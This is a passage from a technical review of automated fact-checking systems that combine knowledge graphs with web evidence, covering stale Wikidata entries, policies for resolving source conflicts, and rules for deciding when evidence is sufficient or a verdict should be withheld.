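Huang and colleagues also tested what evidence to give the judge. Scores on HoVer fell when they gave it only the text, especially on claims that need evidence from four articles, and also fell when they gave it only the triples. The best version used the triples to organise the evidence and the text to supply what extraction had missed.

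The text is especially important in their system because the system does not follow the open-world assumption and labels a claim false if it cannot find an entity for a placeholder. A triple lost in extraction could therefore cause the system to label a true claim false, unless the model finds the fact in the text.

The quality of the model that extracts the triples also matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Mistral-7B, a small open model, at every stage, macro-F1 on two-article claims fell from 77.9% to 65.8%. Using the small model only to match triples, or only to fill in placeholders, lowered the score by about two points, so most of the loss probably came from building the graph.

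Bad triples can still mislead a checker that has the full text. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a document together with a numerical encoding of its triples. For one long document about a cancelled exam, triples extracted by a small model left out the day and the reason for the cancellation, and the checker reached the wrong verdict. Triples from stronger models kept these details, and the verdict was correct.

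In the same study, adding the graph raised the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 60.1% to 72.9% on AggreFact-XSum, a set of news summaries, but lowered it from 76.9% to 73.6% on PubHealth, whose texts are much shorter. Part of the gain may come from training the component that encodes the graph, which the plain model did not have. Chen and colleagues also note that there is no reliable way to measure the quality of extracted graphs, so a developer may not know in advance whether a graph will help or hurt accuracy.

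Pavlíček and colleagues use a graph to find passages but do not show the judge any triples. Their system finds the claim's entities in a graph extracted from the text collection, follows paths of up to two links, and retrieves the passages from which it extracted those links. In their invented example, the claim is that the founder of Acme was born in France. A path from Acme to its founder, Mira, and then to her birthplace, Alder, leads to the passages that state those two facts. The judge reads up to eight passages, including ones that an ordinary search found.

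This design keeps the dates, hedges and speakers, and each passage has a known source. A false triple can still lead to an irrelevant passage, which may displace a useful one, but the judge never reads the triple itself as evidence. However, the judge has to connect the facts itself and read far more text than a handful of triples. The method's benefit is also unproven, because the graph made no difference to what the judge read in a test on very small text collections.

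A system that gives triples to the judge can reduce errors by attaching to each triple the sentence it came from. The judge could then see a "probably" that the triple left out, or notice that the graph has merged two people. If a web page about another Maria Lund adds a criminal conviction to the board member's entry, the triples will show one person who sits on the board and has a conviction. Only the source sentences could reveal that these facts are about two different women. Nguyen and colleagues do part of this by storing the address of the source document with every node and link in their graph.

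## What happens when the graph is out of date, wrong or contradicted by the web?

Roku, a video-streaming company, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose, California, in 2019. Wikidata still listed Los Gatos when Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, audited a set of questions meant to measure how much language models know, many of which took their answers from Wikidata. A fact-checker that uses Wikidata would repeat the mistake.

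### One stale triple in three designs

Suppose someone submits the true claim "Roku is headquartered in San Jose" to the systems described so far. No published test has done this, but the systems' designs suggest what would happen if each used Wikidata.

A graph-first cascade would find the triple (Roku, headquarters location, Los Gatos). A company normally has one headquarters, so the judge would probably refute the claim, and the cascade would stop without searching the web. It would run the search only if the judge returned NEI. The cascade would do better if Wikidata had no headquarters for Roku, because the gap would trigger a web search.

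With parallel retrieval, the judge would receive the Los Gatos triple alongside web passages, some of which would name San Jose. Pages from before 2019 would support the triple. The judge would have the evidence for the right verdict, but the result would depend on how it handles the conflict, and condensing everything into one summary could lose the dates that explain the conflict. *FLEEK* describes a partial safeguard in which the system also checks the web if the graph returns a list of answers, since the list may be incomplete. That rule does not cover a single outdated answer.

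An agent like the one Gong and colleagues built starts with the graph and gives a verdict if the first subgraph seems sufficient. A triple that directly answers the question will often seem sufficient, so the agent could fail in the same way as the cascade. If it continued, it could search for "Roku headquarters move" and find the explanation, but its preference for graph facts could still lead it to choose Los Gatos.

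The stale triple can also cause the opposite error, where a design labels the false claim "Roku is headquartered in Los Gatos" as supported. All three designs could make this error, and the cascade almost certainly would.

### What the audit found

The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, based on which of six reference models can answer them. Li checked the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers against Wikipedia and other sources and sorted the problems into five types.

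| Problem | Example | What it could do to a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata is out of date or wrong | Makran Medical College's founding year is 2015 in Wikidata and 2017 in Wikipedia | The judge refutes a true claim |
| The software reads the wrong date | Wikidata has 1947 for the George Eastman Museum, but the software stored 1905 | The checker gets a fact wrong that the graph has right |
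| The name is ambiguous | "Putnam" could be a town in Connecticut or a county | The checker consults the wrong entry |
| The fact is contested | Wikidata places Loaita Cay in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it | One side's position looks like settled fact |
| Several answers are correct | The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders | The judge refutes a claim that names another founder |

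Ambiguity was the most common problem. Of the 119 changes to the questions, 64 added details to identify the right entity, 51 replaced a question and only four corrected an answer.

Wikidata's reliability varied greatly between relations. In web checks of new candidate questions, it was correct for 100% of river mouths, about 95% of founding years, 75% of founders and 50% of screenwriters, but only 25% of headquarters. Li describes the other 75% or so of headquarters as stale.

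The three-quarters figure for stale headquarters comes from candidates for the hardest tiers, so it does not apply to all headquarters in Wikidata. It also probably rests on a handful of companies, because the ranking of relations draws on 93 web checks in total, made in four rounds and spread over about a dozen kinds of fact.

The benchmark's selection method also favours stale entries, because a question reaches the hardest tiers when strong models' answers don't match the answer key. If the key still lists Los Gatos, a model that correctly answers San Jose fails, and an easy question looks hard. After the audit corrected the answers, every affected question dropped from the hardest tier to an easier one. The audit is good evidence that headquarters entries go stale more often than river mouth entries, but weak evidence of how often entries go stale.

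### When does a different value refute a claim?

A checker may find that the graph does not match a claim for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- The fact is missing. The claim then stays undecided.
- The fact is stale. Los Gatos was correct until 2019, so the triple is still good evidence for a claim about 2018.
- The fact is wrong. Wikidata credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it in bronze, instead of to Alberto Giacometti. No date would make that right.
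- Both values are true. One source may give a person's city of birth and another the country.

A bare triple looks the same in all of these cases except the first. The judge has to work out from other evidence whether a different value is a contradiction. It refutes the claim only if four conditions hold:

1. The relation allows one value at a time, as birthplace does and citizenship does not.
2. The two values exclude each other. Honolulu and Hawaii are different entries, but Honolulu is in Hawaii, so a triple giving Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace does not refute "Obama was born in Honolulu".
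3. Both values refer to the same time.
4. The triple is correct.

The Roku triple meets the first two conditions and fails the third. A checker can test the second condition by looking in the graph for a link that places one location inside the other. Testing the first requires knowledge of the relation, which a language model can usually supply for familiar cases, such as a spouse or a capital city. The model is less reliable for relations such as "creator", where Wikidata sometimes records the foundry.

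Several values for one relation can still be a warning sign, especially if qualifiers are missing. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, cite an estimate that 0.24% of Wikidata statements have several values and lack a required qualifier. That is more than a million statements. In these cases the checker may be unable to determine which value is current.

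### Gaps and errors elsewhere in Wikidata

Volunteers decide much of what Wikidata covers, and most of them work on a few subjects that interest them. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on the resulting gaps. Women make up less than 22% of the people in Wikidata. White people make up 37% of the people but 84% of the scientists. Western artists typically have four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks have nine times as many as non-Western artworks. Half of the content is in 11 languages.

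Some of these gaps reflect the world or the sources that editors use, not decisions on Wikidata, but they affect a fact-checker in the same way. The graph will settle fewer claims about a Nigerian painter than about a French one, so a cascade will send more claims about the Nigerian painter to the web. A checker that treats missing facts as false will also refute more true claims about the Nigerian painter.

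Some facts probably also go stale because few people notice that they have changed. Ripoll and colleagues cite research showing that, on average, Wikipedia editors begin updating a person's article on the day the person dies. A company's change of address attracts less notice.

Wikidata's classification system has more widespread problems. It uses "instance of" to link a thing to its type (Paris to city) and "subclass of" to link a type to a broader one (city to settlement). Zhao and Takeda took five samples of 100 entries from each of six subject areas and checked them against a strict pattern for using these relations. In most areas, at least 40% of the entries broke the pattern, and in some, such as genetics and geography, 80% to nearly 100% did.

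These shares are much higher than the share of false statements. The pattern counts every surplus link as an error, and Zhao and Takeda caution that their strict filter does not show how much of Wikidata is reliable. The problems matter most for claims about what category something belongs to, because a path through a misused link can lead to an absurd category. They matter little for claims about a headquarters or a date of birth.

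### Four ways to handle a conflict

The simplest policy is to trust the graph, and Gong and colleagues come close to this by treating graph facts as more authoritative than web evidence. This policy protects the checker from rumours and planted pages, and it suits facts that rarely change, such as birthplaces and river mouths, but it fails in the Roku example.

A second policy is to trust the newer source. The question-planning system by Nguyen and colleagues similarly favours links dated closest to the claim's publication. This policy would handle Roku well if the dates were available, but most Wikidata statements are undated. Web pages have dates, but a page can be newer than the facts on it. A business directory updated last week may still list an address from 2018. A page planted to mislead is also usually newer than the accurate information it contradicts.

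A report that Roku moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019 is better evidence than a page that only gives the San Jose address, because the report also explains why Los Gatos appears in other sources. When a checker finds two values for a relation that can change, it should therefore search for a report of the change.

The third policy weighs the sources. *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2019) describes a system that applies logical rules to facts from a graph. If a rule needs a fact that the graph lacks, a web tool estimates the probability that the fact is true. If the probability is above 0.5, the system adds the fact with a weight that depends on the probability, so it does not treat uncertain web evidence as certain. The web tool only supplies missing facts, so it would not correct a wrong triple already in the graph.

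Weighing could also settle conflicts. Suppose the graph is right with probability *g* and the web with probability *w*, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the graph is then:

*g*(1 − *w*) / [*g*(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *g*)]

If web evidence is right 80% of the time and the graph is right about 95% of founding years, as in the audit, the graph has an 83% chance of being right when the two disagree. For headquarters, where the audit's figure is 25%, the chance is 8%. The audit's figures are too rough to use directly, but the calculation shows why a checker should set a level of trust for each relation rather than one for the whole graph.

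The fourth policy is to report the conflict. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas (2023), in *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity*, built a tool that leaves much of the decision to the reader. It looks for a triple that matches a fact from ChatGPT. If there is none, it looks for triples with the same subject and relation, or the same subject and object. If it finds none of those either, it considers everything the graph has about the subject. It then shows the reader the closest triples, their sources and a score.

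For "Roku is headquartered in San Jose", the search by subject and relation would return the outdated location, Los Gatos, and the reader could investigate the mismatch. For "Roku is headquartered in Los Gatos", the tool would find an exact match and stop searching. A language model trained on old pages may well produce the old address, so the model and the graph can share a stale fact. The score doesn't prevent this error, because it measures how similar two statements are in meaning, not whether the triple is correct.

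Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas tested a fact-checking tool on 2,000 ChatGPT facts about Greek people, places and events, about 73% of which were correct. It confirmed 85.3% of the correct facts and found the right answer for 58.0% of the wrong ones. The tool can also search a collection of 400 graphs. This lets it confirm or correct more facts, but they note that it can also bring in more contradictory and outdated facts.

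The table compares how the four policies would be likely to handle three kinds of conflict.

| Policy | Stale headquarters | Planted page against a correct triple | Disputed island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the graph | Wrong | Right | Takes the side that the graph lists |
| Trust the newer source | Right, if the dates are known | Wrong | Takes the side of the latest page |
| Weigh the sources | Right, if trust varies by relation | Usually right | May be too certain |
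| Report the conflict | Shows both addresses but may not settle the claim | Gives a rumour more standing than it deserves | Right |

Reporting the conflict suits Loaita Cay, where the dispute is real, but is less helpful for Roku, where one address is out of date. The conflicting-evidence verdict in AVeriTeC is meant for the first kind of case, and a checker that uses it for every mismatch will leave undecided claims that one more search could settle. Gong and colleagues define their task with only two verdicts, supported and refuted, so their system cannot report a conflict in its verdict, though its justification could mention one.

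### Why agreement may prove little

A triple and a web page that agree may not be independent evidence, because both may come from Wikipedia.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and must choose between the same two answers. If their errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability that they are right to 94% (0.64 / 0.68). If one copied the other, the probability stays at 80%.

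Adam and Kliegr's system uses web pages to verify Wikidata statements that lack a reference. It excludes search results that mention Wikipedia, but its checks can still be circular. In one example, the system checked the statement that Václav Havel, the former Czech president, received the Concordia Prize, and confirmed it from a long list of awards on an astrology site's page about him. The site probably did not research the awards itself and may have taken the list from Wikidata, in which case the system was checking Wikidata against a copy of its own data.

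Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) also warn, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, that searching for a triple in its raw form, with the graph's own labels and punctuation, can restrict the results to the page the triple came from. They turn each triple into an ordinary sentence before searching, and they remove Wikipedia pages when checking facts from DBpedia. Removing those pages does not remove copies of them on other sites.

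A better method is to look for the source behind the statement. Another version of Adam and Kliegr's system follows the references in the Wikipedia article and checks the statement against them. For Roku, a company filing or press release about the move would be stronger evidence than any number of business directories.

Disagreement between related sources is more informative than agreement. If Wikidata dates a college to 2015 and Wikipedia dates it to 2017, either at least one of them is wrong or the dates refer to different events, so the checker has to look further.

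### Can the web check the graph?

Methods that look for paths within a graph cannot find errors in the graph, because they assume its facts are true. Checking those facts requires outside evidence. Adam and Kliegr tested this kind of check in 2024 on biomedical statements, using a fixed set of 600 research abstracts instead of a live web search. They took 1,719 true statements from an existing dataset and generated the same number of false ones. For each statement, Llama 3 70B, an open model, chose between three answers: the text directly proves the statement, the text contains some indications that it is true, or the statement cannot be inferred from the text. A statement counted as confirmed only if the model chose the first answer.

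The system's precision was 88% and its recall was 44%, which means it confirmed about 756 true statements and about 103 false ones. Its confirmations were fairly trustworthy, but it failed to confirm more than half of the true statements.

That makes the system a poor detector of errors. Suppose 950 of 1,000 statements in a graph are true, and it performs as it did in the test. It would leave about 532 true statements and 47 false ones unconfirmed, so only about 8% of the unconfirmed statements would be wrong. Adam and Kliegr conclude that the method needs human oversight.

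*FactCheck*, the benchmark that Shami and colleagues built, tests the idea on a larger scale. It has 13,530 facts from three datasets:

- FactBench has 2,800 facts, 54% of them true. Most of its false facts are deliberately altered versions of true ones.
- The YAGO set has 1,386 facts from a graph of that name, 99% of them true.
- The DBpedia set has 9,344 facts, 85% of them true, and its errors are ones that human annotators found in the graph.

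For each fact, the researchers ran up to four Google searches. They stored 2,090,305 documents in total, about 13% of them empty. The system picks the ten most relevant documents for a fact, splits them into short passages and gives passages to the model. The researchers tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the F1 scores from memory and then with web evidence.

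| Model | FactBench, true facts | FactBench, false facts | DBpedia, true facts | DBpedia, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.55 → 0.89 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.68 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
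| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.31 → 0.37 |

Web evidence helped every model on FactBench. On DBpedia it made two models worse at recognising true facts and barely helped any of them find false ones. A program that called every DBpedia fact false would score 0.26 on the false facts, so the models' scores of 0.33 to 0.39 are a small improvement. Shami and colleagues suggest that retrieval is harder on DBpedia because its facts are more varied, with 1,092 relations compared with ten in FactBench. The kind of error may also matter, because web pages often plainly contradict an altered fact, while few pages may discuss the subject of a real mistake in DBpedia.

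On YAGO, every model scored 0.03 or less on the false facts, with or without web evidence. The set contains only about 14 false facts. A model that wrongly rejected 10% of the true facts would raise about 137 false alarms, far more than the number of real errors. Any checker that looks for mistakes in a fairly accurate graph will face the same problem.

The benchmark is also a poor test of whether the web can expose stale facts. It counts a triple as true if the copy of the graph it came from supports it, and the DBpedia copy dates from 2015. If a company has moved since then, a model that reads current pages and correctly rejects the old address could be marked wrong. The models are also small by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the same documents.

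Voting among the four open models did not reliably help. At least three had to agree on a verdict, and larger models or GPT-4o mini broke ties. With web evidence, the vote scored 0.91 and 0.89 on FactBench's true and false facts, the same as Gemma 2 alone. When the models answered from memory with a plain prompt, the vote scored 0.68 to 0.69 on the true facts, below Gemma 2's 0.75. With worked examples in the prompt, it slightly beat the best single model on FactBench.

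Web evidence cut the share of ties from 14–26% to 6–9%. Shami and colleagues warn that the drop may reflect shared evidence. Four models that read the same ten documents can all repeat the same mistake, just as ten websites can copy one Wikipedia article.

Checking every triple in this way would also be slow. Collecting the documents took about six minutes per fact on a small server, so checking the five triples in a typical evidence packet one after another would take half an hour. Fetching fewer pages would cut the time, but the system would still need a way to choose which triples to check.

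Relations that change over time are good candidates for checking, and so are statements without a source. Adam and Kliegr use SPARQL queries to find statements that lack a reference although Wikidata requires one. The queries returned 53 such statements for Havel alone.

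## How does the system decide that it has enough evidence?

Ideally, a checker stops searching and gives a verdict once it has enough evidence to settle the claim. If it stops too early, it guesses or abstains on a claim that one more search would have settled. If it continues for too long, it wastes searches and adds noise to the evidence packet.

### Sufficiency, relevance and confidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. The equivalent for fact-checking is a packet of evidence from which a reader could decide whether the claim is true or false.

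Evidence can be sufficient under this definition and still lead to a wrong verdict. The outdated triple that places Roku in Los Gatos is sufficient to refute the claim that Roku is in San Jose, although the claim is true. A test for sufficiency can therefore detect missing evidence but not incorrect evidence. Contradictory evidence, such as one page that places Roku in Los Gatos and another that places it in San Jose, is usually insufficient.

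Evidence can be relevant without being sufficient. The triple that names AIDAstella's builder is relevant to the claim about Papenburg, but it doesn't settle the claim without the company's location. Five items can each have a high relevance score and still be insufficient together. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved evidence with evidence that annotators had chosen. On ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate, language models were less accurate with retrieved abstracts than with the claim alone.

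A model's confidence in a verdict does not depend only on the evidence it has. It can be sure without any evidence because it remembers the fact, or unsure when the evidence is decisive. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Larger models, such as GPT-4o, often gave a wrong answer in these cases instead of abstaining. Smaller models often abstained or made mistakes even when the context was sufficient. Using both a sufficiency rating and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain raised the share of correct answers, among the answers given, by 2% to 10%.

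### Claims that need more evidence than they seem to

Supporting a claim with several parts requires evidence for every part, but refuting it requires evidence against only one. Suppose a claim has three parts, and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding the evidence on each. The search will find enough evidence to support the claim about 51% of the time if it is true (0.8³), and enough to refute it 80% of the time if one part is false. A system that requires full coverage to support a claim will therefore abstain more often on true claims than on false ones.

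In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) examined 135 errors made by their search agent and attributed 30 to missing or inaccurate outside evidence, including evidence that covered only part of a long claim. They recommend splitting claims until each contains one to three pieces of information. But each part must still make sense alone, which was the problem with the claim about the producer of *Arabia Mountain*.

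The same imbalance is stronger for claims that use "only", "never" or "all". The Los Gatos triple is enough to refute "San Jose is the only city where Roku has had its headquarters", but supporting such a claim requires a complete list of the company's past headquarters. Wikidata lists Washington, New York and Philadelphia as US capitals, but under the open-world assumption this does not prove that Boston was never the capital, so the checker needs a source that presents its list as complete.

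Models also tend to overlook missing details of this kind. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) describes a test that removes information from the evidence while keeping the text fluent, then compares whether models and people still consider the evidence sufficient. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, models were worst at noticing missing adverbial modifiers, such as "until 2019", followed by missing subordinate clauses. Training models to predict sufficiency improved those predictions by up to 17.8 F1 points and their verdicts by up to 2.6 points.

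The judge also has to follow the open-world assumption. Its prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore allows "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim, and requires "insufficient" if the evidence does not address the claim or covers only part of it.

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* Their system, ProClaim, checks scientific claims against research papers, and it may also refute a claim if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. This can make sense for a claim that two proteins interact, since researchers would normally have published the evidence. But it makes stopping early riskier, because the system may refute a claim when its search has simply missed the evidence. On 406 claims about proteins, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the expert label 60.3% of the time when it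 read one abstract that experts had cited, and 52.2% of the time when it read five retrieved abstracts. It refuted too many claims in both tests.

### Four stopping rules

Systems differ in what makes them look for more evidence and in what they do when they reach their limit.

| System | Searches further when | Limit | Verdict at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolli and colleagues | The judge returns NEI on the triples | One web stage | Stands, even if it is NEI |
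| Gong and colleagues | The agent considers its evidence insufficient | A maximum number of steps | A special prompt forces "supported" or "refuted" |
| FIRE | The model is not confident | A maximum number of searches | The model must choose "true" or "false" |
| ProClaim | A sufficiency score is below 0.8 | Four rounds | May be "uncertain" |

The cascade that Kolli and colleagues built uses the judge's NEI verdict to decide whether it has enough evidence. This test is crude when the judge is DeBERTa, the smaller text classifier, because DeBERTa compares the claim with one piece of evidence at a time. It therefore cannot detect that the two triples about AIDAstella are sufficient together, since neither settles the claim alone.

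Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no proper way to handle claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). It was 93.1% accurate on FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted, and 70.2% accurate when the test included NEI claims. If a third of the claims in the larger test were NEI and accuracy on the rest stayed the same, the system labelled about 24% of the NEI claims correctly.

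The model in FIRE uses its own knowledge as well as the evidence gathered so far, so it can answer without searching. To test whether this makes it overconfident, Xie and colleagues required GPT-4o mini to search at least twice for each of 631 claims. The search cost rose from $0.44 to $0.87, while the F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on true claims and from 0.67 to 0.64 on false ones. Stopping when two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical cut the search cost to $0.29 and left the scores almost unchanged.

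These results come from claims mostly about common knowledge, where the model's memory is fairly reliable. For a claim about yesterday's news, the rule is safe only if the model detects that its memory does not cover the claim. A verdict from memory also gives the reader no evidence to inspect.

The system can also ask the model which fact is missing, which gives the next search a target. For example, if the packet shows that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, the model can identify Alder's country as the missing fact. Pavlíček and colleagues tested such a check in their study of where errors arise, but it did not consistently improve verdicts.

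### Training a model to recognise sufficient evidence

Ai and colleagues compared a small trained network with language models at judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The network takes as input ten numbers that summarise the papers found so far, including their similarity to the claim, the share that contradict it and how often other researchers cite them. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the agent stops when the score reaches 0.8.

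They trained the network on SciFact-Open, a set of 279 claims with labels for whether each paper supports or refutes the claim. Where a claim had such papers, they calculated the minority ratio:

*r* = min(supporting papers, refuting papers) / (supporting papers + refuting papers)

Evidence was labelled insufficient if *r* reached 0.5, which happens only when the papers are evenly split, or if all the papers were irrelevant. Three supporting papers and two refuting ones give *r* = 0.4, which counts as sufficient. A "sufficient" label therefore means that the evidence leans one way, and is only a weak guide to its strength. In use, the system overrides a high score if it has found fewer than three papers, except in the last round.

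The test used 40 claims from each of five expert databases on proteins, genes, planets and atomic nuclei. The table averages the published results over all 200 claims. The same agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, collected the evidence and gave the verdict each time.

| Stopping rule | Agreement with the expert label | Average number of sufficiency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 77% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 2.3 |
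| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 2.3 |
| Random score | 70% | 2.9 |
| Always told to continue, but free to stop | 69% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% | 2.4 |
| Fixed number of rounds | 65% | 3.1 |

The trained network clearly beat a fixed number of rounds, but so did a random score, which suggests that part of the gain came from letting the agent stop early. The network's lead over Sonnet was negligible. In a separate test on 101 protein claims, Haiku's scores clustered near 1.0, so it tended to approve whatever evidence the agent had.

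A news checker could not reuse this network directly, because web pages have no citation counts or journal rankings. It could still use the numbers for similarity to the claim and disagreement between sources, but it would have to calculate them from independent sources, not copies.

### What the agent's errors show

Gong and colleagues sorted their agent's wrong verdicts by what happened during the search. The figures are percentages of the wrong verdicts on each benchmark. AggreFact-CNN consists of claims from news summaries, and the agent had to find its own evidence for them.

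| What happened before the wrong verdict | FEVER | HoVer | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-confidence: the agent answered from the first subgraph | 64.8 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Insufficient graph: it expanded the graph and still requested a web search | 29.6 | 74.6 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 98.3 |
| Exhausted steps: it used every step and had to give a verdict | 4.6 | 74.1 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 98.0 |

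The categories overlap because an agent that requests a web search can also run out of steps. On AVeriTeC, over-confidence accounts for 15.0% of the errors and cannot occur together with either of the other two categories, so at least 62.5% of the errors must fall into both of those (75.0 + 72.5 − 85.0). Some errors fit no category, such as those in which the agent expanded the graph and then gave a verdict without searching the web.

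The table doesn't show whether the agent should search more on FEVER and less on AVeriTeC, because it lacks the same figures for correct verdicts. The agent got about 108 of the 1,332 FEVER claims wrong, about 70 of them after stopping at the first subgraph. If it had stopped there on 80% of these claims, its error rate would be 6.6% when it stopped early and 14.3% when it continued, so stopping early would look safer. If it had stopped there on only 40%, the rates would be 13.1% and 4.8%, and continuing would look safer.

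The same problem affects the figures for searches that run out of steps. Difficult claims take more steps and also produce more errors, so a high share of exhausted searches may only reflect the difficulty of the claims. A higher step limit would help if the evidence existed and the agent was close to finding it, but would only add expense if the evidence did not exist.

The forced verdict is easier to criticise because the agent gives it only when it still lacks confidence after its last step, when a person would normally abstain. Gong and colleagues tested only claims with verifiable evidence and allowed only two verdicts, so abstaining could never be scored as correct, though it often would be correct in real use.

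### What an NEI label means in a benchmark

Kolli and colleagues noticed that their system kept finding evidence for FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). They asked two graduate students and a language model whether the evidence was sufficient for a random sample of 150 such claims. At least one of the students judged it sufficient for over 70% of them.

The students often disagreed, giving the same answer for 70.7% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.385. The formula is κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, here about 52%. If they had only two answers to choose from, these figures imply that both judged the evidence sufficient for roughly 46% of the claims, and only one did for another 29%.

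The sample included only claims for which the system had found evidence, so it cannot be used to estimate how many NEI labels in FEVER are out of date. It does show that the label depends on the evidence available. The original annotators worked from Wikipedia, whereas this system could also search the web. A news report can settle a claim that could not be decided from Wikipedia, so the annotators' label and the system's verdict can both be correct.

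Kolli and colleagues conclude that they were justified in leaving NEI claims out of their main test. Their figures are a good reason to distrust the old labels, but a test without NEI claims cannot penalise a system that gives a verdict when it should abstain. Relabelling the claims against the evidence the system retrieved would solve both problems, if annotators could agree on a standard.

How a benchmark creates its NEI examples also affects whether a model learns to recognise insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained DeBERTa on scientific claims whose NEI examples contained only a placeholder in place of evidence. The model recognised placeholders perfectly but failed on all 54 difficult examples, in which the passage was related to the claim but did not settle it. It mostly labelled these claims as supported. After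 training on related but insufficient passages, it recognised about 69% of the difficult examples.

A fact-checker that starts with a knowledge graph may retrieve no evidence, or related evidence that doesn't settle the claim. If the entity linker finds no match, the evidence packet is empty, and even a poor judge can recognise that. If the claim is about who built a ship and the packet contains five triples about that ship but none about its builder, the judge has to notice the missing fact, which is harder. A good NEI score on a benchmark with mostly empty or unrelated evidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether a cascade will search the web when it should.

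Checking difficult examples by hand is worthwhile too. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators review 250 passages that an automatic rule had selected as related to a claim but insufficient to settle it. In 10.8% of cases, the passage did settle the claim, or the example was ambiguous or invalid.

Systems that retrieve their own evidence do very badly on the undecided verdicts. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on either NEI or conflicting evidence.

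### Judging with the decisive evidence removed

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether judges can tell when evidence is sufficient. They gave several open models, acting as judges, the same packets of evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEI (not enough information) and 45 conflicting. Each packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages on similar topics written for other claims, and the models could not search for more.

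| Judge | Correct verdicts | NEI verdicts | Supported claims found (of 105) | Other verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 72 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 44 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 44 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 218 | 19 | 72% |

The 27B model was less accurate than the 9B model from the same family because it abstained more often. For example, one claim said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model returned "supported", which matched the reference label. The 27B model returned NEI because it could not confirm the names. This was a reasonable reading of the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim.

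Which judge is better depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Excluding NEI verdicts, the 9B model was right 153 times and wrong 50 times, and the 27B model was right 118 times and wrong 28 times. The larger model gave 35 fewer correct verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones. It is preferable if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Larger models do not necessarily abstain more, since Joren and colleagues found the opposite in question answering. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompt with the 9B model and ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off.

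All four judges did reasonably well on NEI claims, with 33 to 42 of the 45 correct, partly because a judge that often abstains will get many of them right by default. Conflicting evidence was much harder, with the 9B model recognising seven of the 45 conflicting claims and each of the others recognising one or none.

The researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. They ran this test on the two Qwen judges and on two versions of a procedure in which some models propose quotations for or against the claim and another model audits them. All four should have abstained every time, but each decided between 21 and 43 of the 300 claims (7% to 14%). The 27B judge decided the fewest and the 9B judge the most.

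Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label, which is far better than guessing, since no label covered more than 35% of the claims. The models may have remembered the answers, as Joren and colleagues found in question answering. But some of the passages for other claims may also have been informative, because the researchers chose them for their similarity to the claim. Running the judges with an empty packet would help separate the two explanations.

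Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the procedure with an auditor requires a quotation for every verdict. But a model can badly misread the passage it quotes. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage was about an unrelated story and mentioned a prank website called React 365. The models quoted it as evidence against the claim and the 9B auditor accepted it, so the verdict was "refuted". Checking that the quotation exists would not have caught this mistake.

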